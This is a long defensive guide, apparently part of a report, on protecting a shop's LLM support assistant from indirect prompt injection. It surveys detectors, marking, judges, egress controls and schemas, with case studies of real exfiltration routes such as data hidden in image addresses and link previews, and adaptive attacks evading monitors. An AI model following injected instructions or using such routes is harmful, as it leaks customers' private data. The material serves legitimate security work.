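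When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without any defence, roughly 50 to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the same model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply, although GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most of the tests. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended at least datamarking, with encoding only for the most capable models, and advised against delimiting. They also suggested choosing a new random marker for every request, on the assumption that an attacker has already read the system prompt.

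These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are obsolete, the 1,000 attacks were variations on one simple idea, and nobody adapted them to the marking. When Microsoft announced Spotlighting, it reported a different drop, from more than 20% to below the threshold of detection, so the size of the effect depends on the test.

Hines and colleagues say they don't fully understand why marking works, but they offer a comparison with early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Engineers moved the tones to frequencies that speech doesn't use, which ended accidental interference but didn't stop people from deliberately playing the tones to get free calls. The lasting fix was a separate channel for control signals, which current language models lack.

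A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), tested seven published defences, including Spotlighting, first against fixed attacks and then against adaptive ones, which changed in response to the results. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% across the seven with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap was smaller on a Llama model, at 11.5 percentage points. These averages don't give a rate for Spotlighting alone, but they are a good reason not to expect its original 3% against a persistent attacker.

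Marking is still worth having because it takes little effort. The shop can datamark the body of each e-mail and the delivery note in each order record. It should first try this on old tickets to check that the assistant still reads addresses and order numbers correctly and doesn't copy the marks into its replies. The software can mark only text that has been identified as untrusted, so a complaint that an employee pastes into their own message will go through unmarked.

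### Classifying text before the model reads it

An injection classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an injection. The application raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate e-mails.

Prompt Shields is a commercial classifier from Microsoft that other companies' software can call through the Azure AI Content Safety service. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new ones appear. The classifier only reports what it finds, so the application has to block the prompt or take some other defensive action. Alerts can also go to Microsoft's security console, where staff can compare them with other signs of an attack.

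When an e-mail triggers an alert, the shop's best choice is probably to send the ticket to an employee who answers it without the assistant. A false alarm then takes up only a few minutes of the employee's time. If the shop rejected the e-mail instead, a false alarm would lose a real customer's complaint. Deleting only the suspicious passage might remove the customer's question.

TaskTracker, an openly released detector, runs a language model and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally, before and after it reads the outside text. A simple classifier then uses the difference to judge whether the model has drifted from the user's task. The shop can't see the activations of a model it rents, but it could run a small open model just for detection. It would then have to host that model and process every e-mail twice.

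Another option is an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to flag injections. A judge can use more of the context than a text classifier, but it costs more to run. It also has to read the attacker's text, so an injection might influence its verdict.

Whichever detector the shop chooses, it should check every tool result as well as the e-mail that opens the ticket. An injection stays in the model's input, and the model processes it again at each later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that in four-step tasks with an undefended agent, an injection that arrived in the first step succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for one that arrived in the third. The shop's assistant usually looks up the order first, so an injection in an unchecked delivery note would arrive when it is most likely to succeed.

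### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company screens a million documents, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of the malicious ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alert | 5 | 989,901 |

The team gets 10,094 alerts, and fewer than 1% of them are real. The general formula is

share of real alerts = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

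where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and p is the share of documents that are malicious. Here p is only 0.0001, so even a small f produces far more alerts than the attacks do.

Catching all 100 attacks would hardly help, because it would add only five real alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alerts to about 1,000 and raise the share of alerts that are real to nearly 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, the classifier could flag only about one harmless document in 10,500.

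If an employee needs four minutes to check each alert, 10,094 alerts take about 670 hours. The employee would also see more than a hundred false alerts for each real one, and might well start dismissing alerts without reading them.

The same classifier could suit the shop, which handles far less text. The shop receives 9,000 tickets in three months. Suppose four contain injections. The classifier would raise about 90 false alarms, or roughly one a day, and checking them would take six hours in total. Only about 4% of the alerts would be real, but the staff would have time to look at each one.

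These errors probably won't affect all customers equally. Wen and colleagues point out that detectors can mistake harmless requests and instructions for attacks. A business customer who always includes detailed instructions for the warehouse might trigger an alert with every order. The shop should therefore count its false alarms and check which customers they affect.

### What the LLMail-Inject challenge found

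Microsoft and academic researchers tested these defences on e-mail in a public contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 participants wrote e-mails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message its user had not requested. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions, and a second phase that spring drew another 90,916.

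The first phase had 40 tasks. Each combined one of four situations, one of two models (Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini) and one of five defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, an LLM judge, or all four together). In two situations the assistant summarised recent e-mails, which always included the attacker's. In the other two it answered a question, so the attacker's e-mail also had to turn up in a search. The last situation was the closest to the shop's leak, because the attacker had to make the assistant send out a figure from somebody else's e-mail.

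Participants knew in general terms how each defence worked. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but after every attempt they learned which stages had succeeded, and there was no penalty for failing. In the first phase, about 3,000 submissions (less than 1%) got past the defence and sent the right content to the right address.

That percentage makes the defences look stronger than they were, because a team could keep trying until something worked. The table gives other measures from the first phase. The team results are for the situation where the attacker had to extract a figure from GPT-4o-mini. The number of tries is averaged over all situations, but only for teams that eventually succeeded.

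| Defence | Teams that got past it | Average tries before the first success | Attacks detected in a later replay | False alarms on real e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | | | |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 5% |
| All together | 17% | | 99.8% | 10% |

(Spotlighting has no detection rate because it doesn't detect anything.) Only some of the teams attempted each task, so the 17% could be a single team out of six. The number of tries also varied widely. For Prompt Shields, the standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the average of 89, so many teams must have needed far fewer tries than the average.

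Microsoft's own product did worst among the detectors, so there is little reason to suspect the organisers of favouring it. But it raised no false alarms on a sample of 1,000 real e-mails from the energy company Enron. The Wilson interval for 0 in 1,000 goes up to about 0.4%, so there could still be almost 4,000 false alarms in a million harmless e-mails. At the LLM judge's 5% false-alarm rate, there would be about 50,000, alongside 99 real alerts if there were also 100 malicious e-mails.

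The detection and false alarm figures may not correspond exactly, because the replay could have used stricter thresholds than the test on the Enron mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the detectors' combined false alarm rate of 10% too high for real use without further calibration. At the shop, that rate would keep 900 of the 9,000 tickets from reaching the assistant.

The results also suggest that evading detection makes an attack less effective. About 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged made the model call the send tool, compared with 4% of the rest. The true difference is probably smaller, because submissions to the tasks defended only by Spotlighting always counted as undetected, and Spotlighting is meant to reduce such calls.

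With long inputs, Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that this was because the model couldn't process the marked text. An assistant with that problem would resist injection but be useless to customers, so when the shop tests a defence, it should also count how many honest questions the assistant still answers correctly.

### Training the model to put instructions in order

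A model learns the order of priority among developer, user and tool messages from training examples. In some examples the instructions conflict, such as when a user asks for a summary of an e-mail that contains an instruction to do something else. The training rewards the model for completing the summary and penalises it for following the instruction in the e-mail.

The rewards should also account for progress on the user's task, because a model that refused all work would never follow an injection. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a step 2 points if the model identifies and refuses the injection and subtracts 8 if the attack succeeds. It separately adds 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and subtracts 2.5 for a wasted step. A model that refuses the injection therefore gets 3.2 points if it also advances the task and −0.5 if it wastes the step.

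The shop's assistant presents a harder problem because customers often phrase what they want as an instruction, and the assistant is supposed to act on it when an employee asks it to deal with a ticket. A model that ignored every instruction in an e-mail could not change a delivery date at a customer's request. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that defences should consider whom an instruction addresses, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the proposed action. A request to change the sender's own delivery date passes all three checks, while a request for another customer's address fails at least the last two.

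Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that this made the model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. They still consider such training insufficient by itself, because nobody can list all possible attacks. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

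A model trained this way may learn what the example attacks look like instead of whose instructions to follow. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 standard attacks to make them less conspicuous, without changing their goal, position or target tool. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. Against the open text classifier PIGuard, it rose from 14.6% to 33.3%. With only 48 cases, the increase for Meta SecAlign is from 3 successes to 10, but the success rate rose against every defence they tested.

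Their own approach is to keep changing the attacks during training, so that the model always trains on attacks it currently fails to resist. In their tests, this cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. OpenAI also retrains its models after finding new attacks.

The LLMail-Inject e-mails caused similar problems for Meta SecAlign when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on models that were not in the contest.

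| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 23% |

Meta SecAlign had scored below 5% on earlier benchmarks, and GPT-5 had scored at most 0.2% on those involving agents. Those benchmarks used a few attack templates, while hundreds of people competing for prizes wrote the contest's e-mails. Comparing the models cannot isolate the effect of training for instruction priority, because they also differ in size, data and reasoning.

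Newer models resist prompt injection better. Companies publish their test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation, with few failures in direct chat and more when the attack came through tools or outside content.

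The indirect failure rate is the relevant one for the shop's tickets. At 2.87%, about one attack in 35 succeeds, and a stranger can send 35 e-mails in an afternoon. The direct failure rate is almost 300 times lower, but the two tests may have used attacks of different quality, so this doesn't prove that tool results are 300 times more dangerous than chat.

In its system card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The comparison is with Anthropic's own earlier models, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 is more robust than GPT-6 Sol. Both companies have since released successors. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The shop should look up the card for the exact model it rents and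 check whether the attackers in the tests could adapt their attacks.

### Phrase lists and the case for filters

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. After the leak, somebody at the shop will probably suggest blocking e-mails that contain the stranger's wording. David C of the NCSC warns against this because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. A list also misses injections that resemble normal business mail, as many of the successful LLMail-Inject submissions did. Broadening the list to catch those would block ordinary customers who write "please send" or "can you forward".

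In the contest's second phase, the organisers tested a more sophisticated list that blocked the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them. The list may have stopped participants from reusing old attacks, but they invented new ones, and 3,688 distinct submissions still made the model call the send tool. An updated version of Prompt Shields detected only 49% of these submissions, compared with 68% of the attacks from the first phase.

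Classifiers generalise better than lists, but attackers can still get past them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The majority of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

Filters still make sense as one layer among several. In the second phase, no submission got past all the defences together on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several things at once, including the system prompt and the judge's instructions, so they can't tell which change helped most. But the detectors seem to miss different attacks. In the replay, Prompt Shields missed 39.6% and TaskTracker missed 23.9%, but only 11% got past both, close to the figure of about 9.5% expected if their misses were independent.

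Filters can also give early warning. An attacker usually has to refine an injection before it works, and David C recommends watching for the failed tool calls that this produces. Alerts from a classifier serve the same purpose. Even a detector that catches 60% of attempts would probably raise several alerts while an attacker tried a few dozen versions. Unlike in the contest, where failed attempts had no consequences, the shop can respond to a cluster of alerts by taking the assistant off e-mail tickets until someone has read them.

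During containment, the shop can add the stranger's exact wording to a block list, but it still needs a deterministic limit on whose orders the assistant can open.

David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. Besides checking the vendor's detection rate, the shop should run the product on a few thousand of its own old tickets and count the false alarms, because its customers' e-mails may look very different from the ones the vendor used.

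## Checking what the model sends out

Checking what leaves the application doesn't depend on recognising an injection, which no input filter does reliably. The model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into a picture on a screen, a web request or an e-mail. The shop's engineers can write that software to block certain effects whatever the model wrote.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the problem in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both. The shop can't remove the source, because it wants strangers to e-mail it, but it can restrict the sinks.

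Reading the assistant's answers does not replace checking its outgoing requests. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically fetched previews of web addresses. The attacks caused an unintended outgoing request about 89% of the time. In 95% of the successful attacks, a safety check on the answer's text found nothing wrong, because the answer was harmless and the data had left in the web request.

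The shop has five kinds of exit to consider:

| Exit | How data leaves | Control | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser loads it automatically | Load images only from approved servers | No pictures from elsewhere |
| Link in an answer | Somebody clicks on it | Remove or check unapproved addresses | Missing links, extra warnings |
| HTML | The browser interprets it as part of the page | Escape it, so that it appears as plain text | Less formatting |
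| Outgoing message | The send tool delivers it | Check the recipient and the content | Some replies wait for an employee |
| Tool argument | The tool passes it to another system | Check each value and destination | Some legitimate calls fail |

### Images and Microsoft's repair

Chat applications usually let a model format its answers in markdown, which the application converts into HTML. Markdown can include images, and in the attack that Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft, private data could leave in an image's address.

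Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* is Rehberger's own account of a flaw in the assistant in Microsoft's search engine. He reported the flaw on 8 April 2023 and heard on 15 June that Microsoft had fixed it, and the earlier tests no longer worked. At least part of the fix was a content security policy, a list of permitted servers that a website sends with a page and the browser enforces. Bing's list allowed images from four of Microsoft's own addresses, so the assistant could still show pictures it had created.

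Microsoft says it looks for variants of each reported flaw. In this case it also blocked related ways for data to leave, including the generation of certain untrusted links. That is the right response to such a report, although EchoLeak later got data out of another Microsoft assistant.

Other companies have removed outside images. Gemini doesn't render them, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that GitHub stopped showing any images in Copilot Chat, its coding assistant, after a researcher found a critical flaw there in June 2025. Programmers can do without pictures in a chat about code, but the shop's customers may want to see a product. The shop could have the model give a product number and let the shop's software look up the photo. The model would never write an image address, so it couldn't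 hide anything in one.

### Where lists of approved destinations fail

A deterministic list of approved destinations can still contain the wrong entries. In 2025, the security company Noma found a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An attacker could submit an injection through a web form for sales enquiries, and an agent would read it when an employee later asked about the enquiry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce's list of approved domains included one that had expired. Anyone could have bought it cheaply and received customers' data there. Salesforce took back the domain and began blocking agents from sending output to addresses that weren't on a trusted list.

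An approved domain can be a risk even if it hasn't lapsed. Willison describes a flaw in the e-mail assistant Superhuman, disclosed in January 2026, in which one malicious e-mail could send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker. Superhuman had approved a Google domain for images, but the same domain hosts forms that anyone can create, including attackers.

For these reasons, PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* advises against wildcards, which approve a whole group of addresses at once, when they cover sites that host other people's content. It also recommends blocking images from an approved site unless the agent needs them. This second precaution is easy to skip, since Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to approve each outside source they connect. Its example is docs.google.com, the same domain as in the Superhuman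 case. Staff need links to their own documents, and a link normally loads only when someone clicks it. Images load automatically, so the administrator should approve the domain for links only.

Several people may also be adding addresses to the list. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an approved address is allowed throughout a company's Salesforce system, not just for its agents. A colleague who approves a site for a marketing page could therefore unknowingly let the assistant send data there. For each domain on the list, somebody at the shop should check every few months who owns it and who can put content on it.

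### Links

OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites for ChatGPT's browsing, and *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first address may miss the real destination. A strict list also causes so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

ChatGPT instead checks the exact address. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, collects addresses from public web pages. ChatGPT opens an address if it is already in that collection, because it then probably doesn't contain the user's private data. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries a different site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. Rehberger calls this a significant improvement in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*,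 but notes that small amounts of information can still leak.

The rule would work badly for the shop because customers would get a warning about the link they most want. A parcel's tracking link contains a number that belongs to one customer, so it shouldn't appear in any public collection. The shop's software can build that link from the order record, add it after the model finishes writing, and remove every other URL from the answer. According to Willison, Amazon went further and fixed its business assistant Q by preventing links from appearing at all.

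Gemini checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for recognising dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a notice. This preserves most ordinary links, but the defence is probabilistic because a new dangerous site may not have been flagged yet.

A team that is unsure how many useful links it would lose can measure this before removing any. *Untrusted URL monitoring*, from the workplace search company Glean, describes one setting that only records untrusted links and another that removes those of medium or higher severity. The first setting is useful for a trial, but it doesn't protect users because it delivers the answer unchanged.

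### HTML and database queries

If the ticket view inserts the assistant's draft into a web page unchanged, any program code in the draft runs in the employee's browser and can use the employee's login. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends treating the model like any other user whose input might be hostile.

The main control is escaping, which replaces characters that the browser would interpret as HTML with codes that it displays as ordinary text. The correct method depends on where the text is going. A web page needs HTML escaping, while a database needs parameterised queries. These queries can't protect a model's input, but they do protect a database from the model's output.

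OWASP includes e-mail templates among the risks, so the shop should also escape a reply before inserting it into its customer e-mail template. Full escaping would remove bold type and lists, but the shop can restore them by converting a few harmless formatting marks itself. A content security policy gives some protection if an engineer forgets to escape a field.

### Outgoing messages

A link that is fairly safe in the shop's own chat may not be safe in a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram. These apps fetch the page behind a link to show a preview, and PromptArmor points out that this makes the same kind of request as a click. Data in the address can therefore leave as soon as the message appears. Willison (2024) reports Rehberger's point that software posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. If the shop's assistant posts summaries in a staff channel, turning them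 off only means that colleagues see a bare link.

For e-mail, the harder problem is the content. Restricting replies to the address on the ticket didn't help when the attacker had sent the ticket. A data-loss check can compare any addresses, phone numbers and order numbers in the reply with the customer database. It would have stopped the original leak, because the reply contained somebody else's home address. But the check recognises data only in the forms it was written to detect, and a model can describe the same facts in other words.

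The shop can avoid that weakness by having its software ignore the wording and hold every reply written after the assistant opened an order that didn't belong to the sender. There were 41 such lookups in three months, so an employee would have to read about one held reply every two days. Most would be innocent, but there would be far fewer of them than the roughly 900 tickets the four input defences combined would have held back over the same period.

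Another option is to keep sensitive data from the model. Salesforce can replace sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model, which then can't disclose them in any wording. PromptArmor lists ten kinds of data that Salesforce can recognise by their pattern, including names, phone numbers and passport numbers. Home addresses aren't on the list, so a shop using this feature would have to mask the address field explicitly. If the shop's software later fills in the placeholders, it must use only the details of the customer who will receive the reply. The drawback is that the assistant could no longer detect a misspelt street name.

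### Tool arguments

Controls on the visible answer don't cover what the model passes to its tools. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a flaw in which Gemini's protections for images and links didn't apply to its browsing tool, so the tool could leak a user's saved information and location. Google has since changed the tool.

A tool argument is safest when it has little room for extra information. The shop's courier tool should accept a tracking number, check that it belongs to the current order and build the web address itself. Engineers can limit amounts in the same way. OpenAI draws a comparison with human support, where companies expect customers to mislead staff now and then, so their refund systems cap what staff can pay out.

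Some tools, such as web search, need free text. ChatGPT's Safe Url check is designed to detect when information from the conversation would go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. *Silent Egress* found that such checks can miss data split across several requests if they look at each request alone, so the shop should count and compare all the requests in a conversation.

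Checking the arguments of tool calls cannot prevent every leak. Microsoft points out that the mere fact of a tool call can convey one bit of information to an attacker who can observe it, which is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A home address would take a couple of hundred bits, and that many calls in one conversation would be easy to notice.

### Judging output by its meaning

Fixed rules can't decide whether an unusual action is what the user wanted, but a classifier or a second language model can try. The best-documented example is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a second model judges actions that would otherwise need the user's approval.

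In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, because those are where an injection would enter. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, since a misled agent might produce a persuasive excuse. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons more slowly about whatever it flagged.

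| Test set | Quick step alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls, wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request, missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second step removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine cases out of 52, with a Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

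That mistake shows that such a filter remains probabilistic, because consent is a matter of interpretation and the judge is another language model interpreting text. Suppose the shop adopted a judge with these error rates, the injection against the shop's model succeeded 30% of the time, and the judge's failures were independent of the model's. Each malicious e-mail would then have a 1.7% chance of causing a leak, and a hundred of them would have an 82% chance of causing at least one.

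Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge now misses 7% of artificial attacks, down from 12% before two weeks of tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The judge also now checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. Sending secrets outside is now a "hard deny", a category that the judge may never approve. This rule is not fully deterministic, because the judge still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category.

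In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the judge switched off, so this is weaker evidence for the judge than it seems. The effect of automatic review was clearer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time (42 attacks) with review. OpenAI released a new version of the review feature shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

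When an employee of the shop asks the assistant to deal with a ticket, a judge that sees only this request and a call to send an address can't tell whose address it should be. Coding agents mostly avoid this problem. The shop's software would have to supply the sender's customer number from the ticket system, and then a simple comparison would work better than a judge. In the website chat, the attacker is the user, so a judge that checks for the user's consent will find it. A judge is more useful for cases that no rule covers, such as a reply that asks a customer to pay by bank transfer to an unfamiliar account.

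### Lockdown Mode and the flaw that undid it

Lockdown Mode is a single ChatGPT setting that applies several limits on outbound requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for enterprise plans on 13 February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request reaches an attacker's server. It can't download files and may not display images in ordinary answers. The setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT works through longer tasks on the web.

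The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the loss of function significant, and OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most users. Lockdown Mode also doesn't stop injections. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that hidden text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and that the setting isn't guaranteed to keep data from leaving.

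Connected apps are one remaining way for data to get out. In company workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't switch them all off, and administrators have to choose which to allow. OpenAI advises them to ask who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app creates no visible result, although it can supply the data an attacker wants. Writing is riskier, and OpenAI recommends against it if an outsider might see what the app wrote. By that standard, the shop's send tool is in the highest risk group, because its purpose is to write to outsiders.

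The security company Check Point found another route for data to leave ChatGPT, through the web page previews it can show inside a conversation. These previews are supposed to run in a sandbox, an enclosed area that can't contact outside servers without the user's consent. A flaw let content open outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions didn't apply. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), chat data could leave this way, and in the desktop application the victim didn't have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details became public in November.

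An exit rule works only if every part of the application enforces it, and the preview didn't. The model played no part in this failure, and the limits on browsing may have worked as designed. Rehberger had found the same kind of enforcement gap years earlier, when OpenAI's first link check was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps. His explanation is that not every developer in a large company knows that a protection exists. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, which OpenAI documents but a user could easily overlook.

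The shop should therefore list every place where the assistant's output can cause a request, and give each one its own rule:

| Where the request starts | Where the rule has to be |
|---|---|
| The shop's servers, through a tool | A network gateway that allows only approved destinations |
| A customer's or employee's browser | The content security policy of the chat and the ticket view |
| The shop's phone app | The app's own code for displaying answers |
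| The recipient's mail program | The software that composes the e-mail, since the shop controls nothing after that |

A new feature may need a new row in this table. If the shop adds a preview of returns labels, for example, someone has to decide what the preview may load before customers can use it.

The gateway can also reveal a missing rule on the servers. If the assistant's servers need to contact only the model provider, the courier and the mail system, an attempt to reach anywhere else should trigger an alert, even when the gateway blocks it. *Silent Egress* recorded no false alarms from network traffic in its control runs, though a laboratory setup has far less legitimate traffic than a shop. Requests from customers' browsers don't pass through the gateway, but browsers can report violations of a content security policy to an address the shop chooses, and the engineers can collect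 both kinds of alert in one place.

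## Structured output schemas

The controls on exits deal with text that the model has already written, but for some steps the shop can also restrict what the model writes. An output schema is a fixed format of named, typed fields that the model's answer must fit. Developers usually write it for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. For example, the assistant has to sort each ticket before anyone answers it, and it can do that without writing a sentence.

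### How software enforces a schema

The simpler method is to check the answer afterwards. The prompt describes the format, a program called a validator rejects any answer that doesn't fit, and the model tries again. Suppose the permitted urgency levels are "low", "normal" and "high", but the model writes "urgent" 40% of the time. Three independent tries will all fail 6.4% of the time. Validation blocks every invalid answer but can't guarantee a valid one, so the shop needs a rule for failures, such as passing the ticket to an employee.

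The other method, constrained decoding, makes most invalid answers impossible. The model's provider turns the schema into a grammar. Before the model picks each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and scales up the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

new probability of a permitted token = old probability / Z

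where Z is the total probability the model gave to all permitted tokens. If each urgency level is one token, Z in this example is 0.6:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| urgent | 40% | 0% |
| high | 30% | 50% |
| normal | 24% | 40% |
| low | 6% | 10% |

Providers offer both strict and looser versions of structured output, and their names are easy to confuse. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the feature of that name follows the developer's schema, while the older JSON mode only ensures valid JSON and so still needs a validator. The model-hosting company Groq has a strict mode that uses constrained decoding and a "best-effort" mode that can return valid JSON with the wrong fields, according to Groq's *Structured outputs*.

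Even the strict versions have exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three: the model may refuse the request, the answer may be cut off at the length limit, or a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. Anthropic's feature also doesn't support minimum and maximum values for numbers, while OpenAI's does, except on models that a customer has fine-tuned. Anthropic's grammar for answers doesn't cover tool calls, which have their own strict setting. The shop should therefore run a validator even when the provider uses constrained decoding. Validation takes almost no time and catches all of these cases.

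### A ticket with 30 possible answers

Suppose the sorting step has this schema:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Category | delivery, return, payment, product, other |
| Urgency | low, normal, high |
| Is it about an existing order? | yes, no |

The schema allows 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 possible answers. An injection in the e-mail can make the model choose the wrong one, but it can't make the model write anything outside those 30, so the engineers can test how the next step handles each of them. Each ticket passes at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, to that step, which is too little for a home address of a couple of hundred bits. The sorting step doesn't need access to the order database anyway.

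Suppose somebody adds a summary field so that the next step knows what the customer wants. If the summary can be 50 tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are up to 10²⁵⁰ possible summaries (about 830 bits), too many to test. Worse, a summary can contain an instruction. If the sorting model copies or paraphrases the stranger's text into that field, the next model reads it as part of its own input, and the text now appears to come from the shop's software. A shorter limit helps little, because an instruction can fit in ten words.

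If the next step needs a summary, the software should treat it as untrusted content, like the e-mail. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to pass untrusted text in a user message, never in the higher-priority developer message.

### Measured effects on attacks

Few studies have measured how much a schema reduces attack success. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) replayed 22,899 distinct e-mails from the LLMail-Inject contest on GPT-5 mini, and 649 succeeded. They then tested those 649 against three defences. The first required the model to turn each e-mail into a JSON summary with fields for the sender, subject, content and requested actions. The second used one model to read the e-mail and gave another access to the send tool. The third combined both defences.

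| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| JSON summary only | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate models only | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

The JSON summary did much less on its own because the same model had read the raw e-mail and could still call the send tool. In the tasks where the attacker wanted a figure from somebody else's e-mail, 28.3% of the attacks still worked. Even that result probably overstates the schema's effect, because the 649 e-mails were included for having succeeded once, and some would have failed on a second try with no defence.

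It is also unclear whether the schema adds anything once the models are separate, since the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. A simple pattern check found injected content in 63.7% of the summaries that reached the second model. That model didn't act on it, but Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, didn't test attacks designed to survive being summarised.

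Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, went further and banned free text between the two models. The reading model may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. A long series of numbers could spell out a message, so they also keep lists short. They built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version:

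| Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed fields | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

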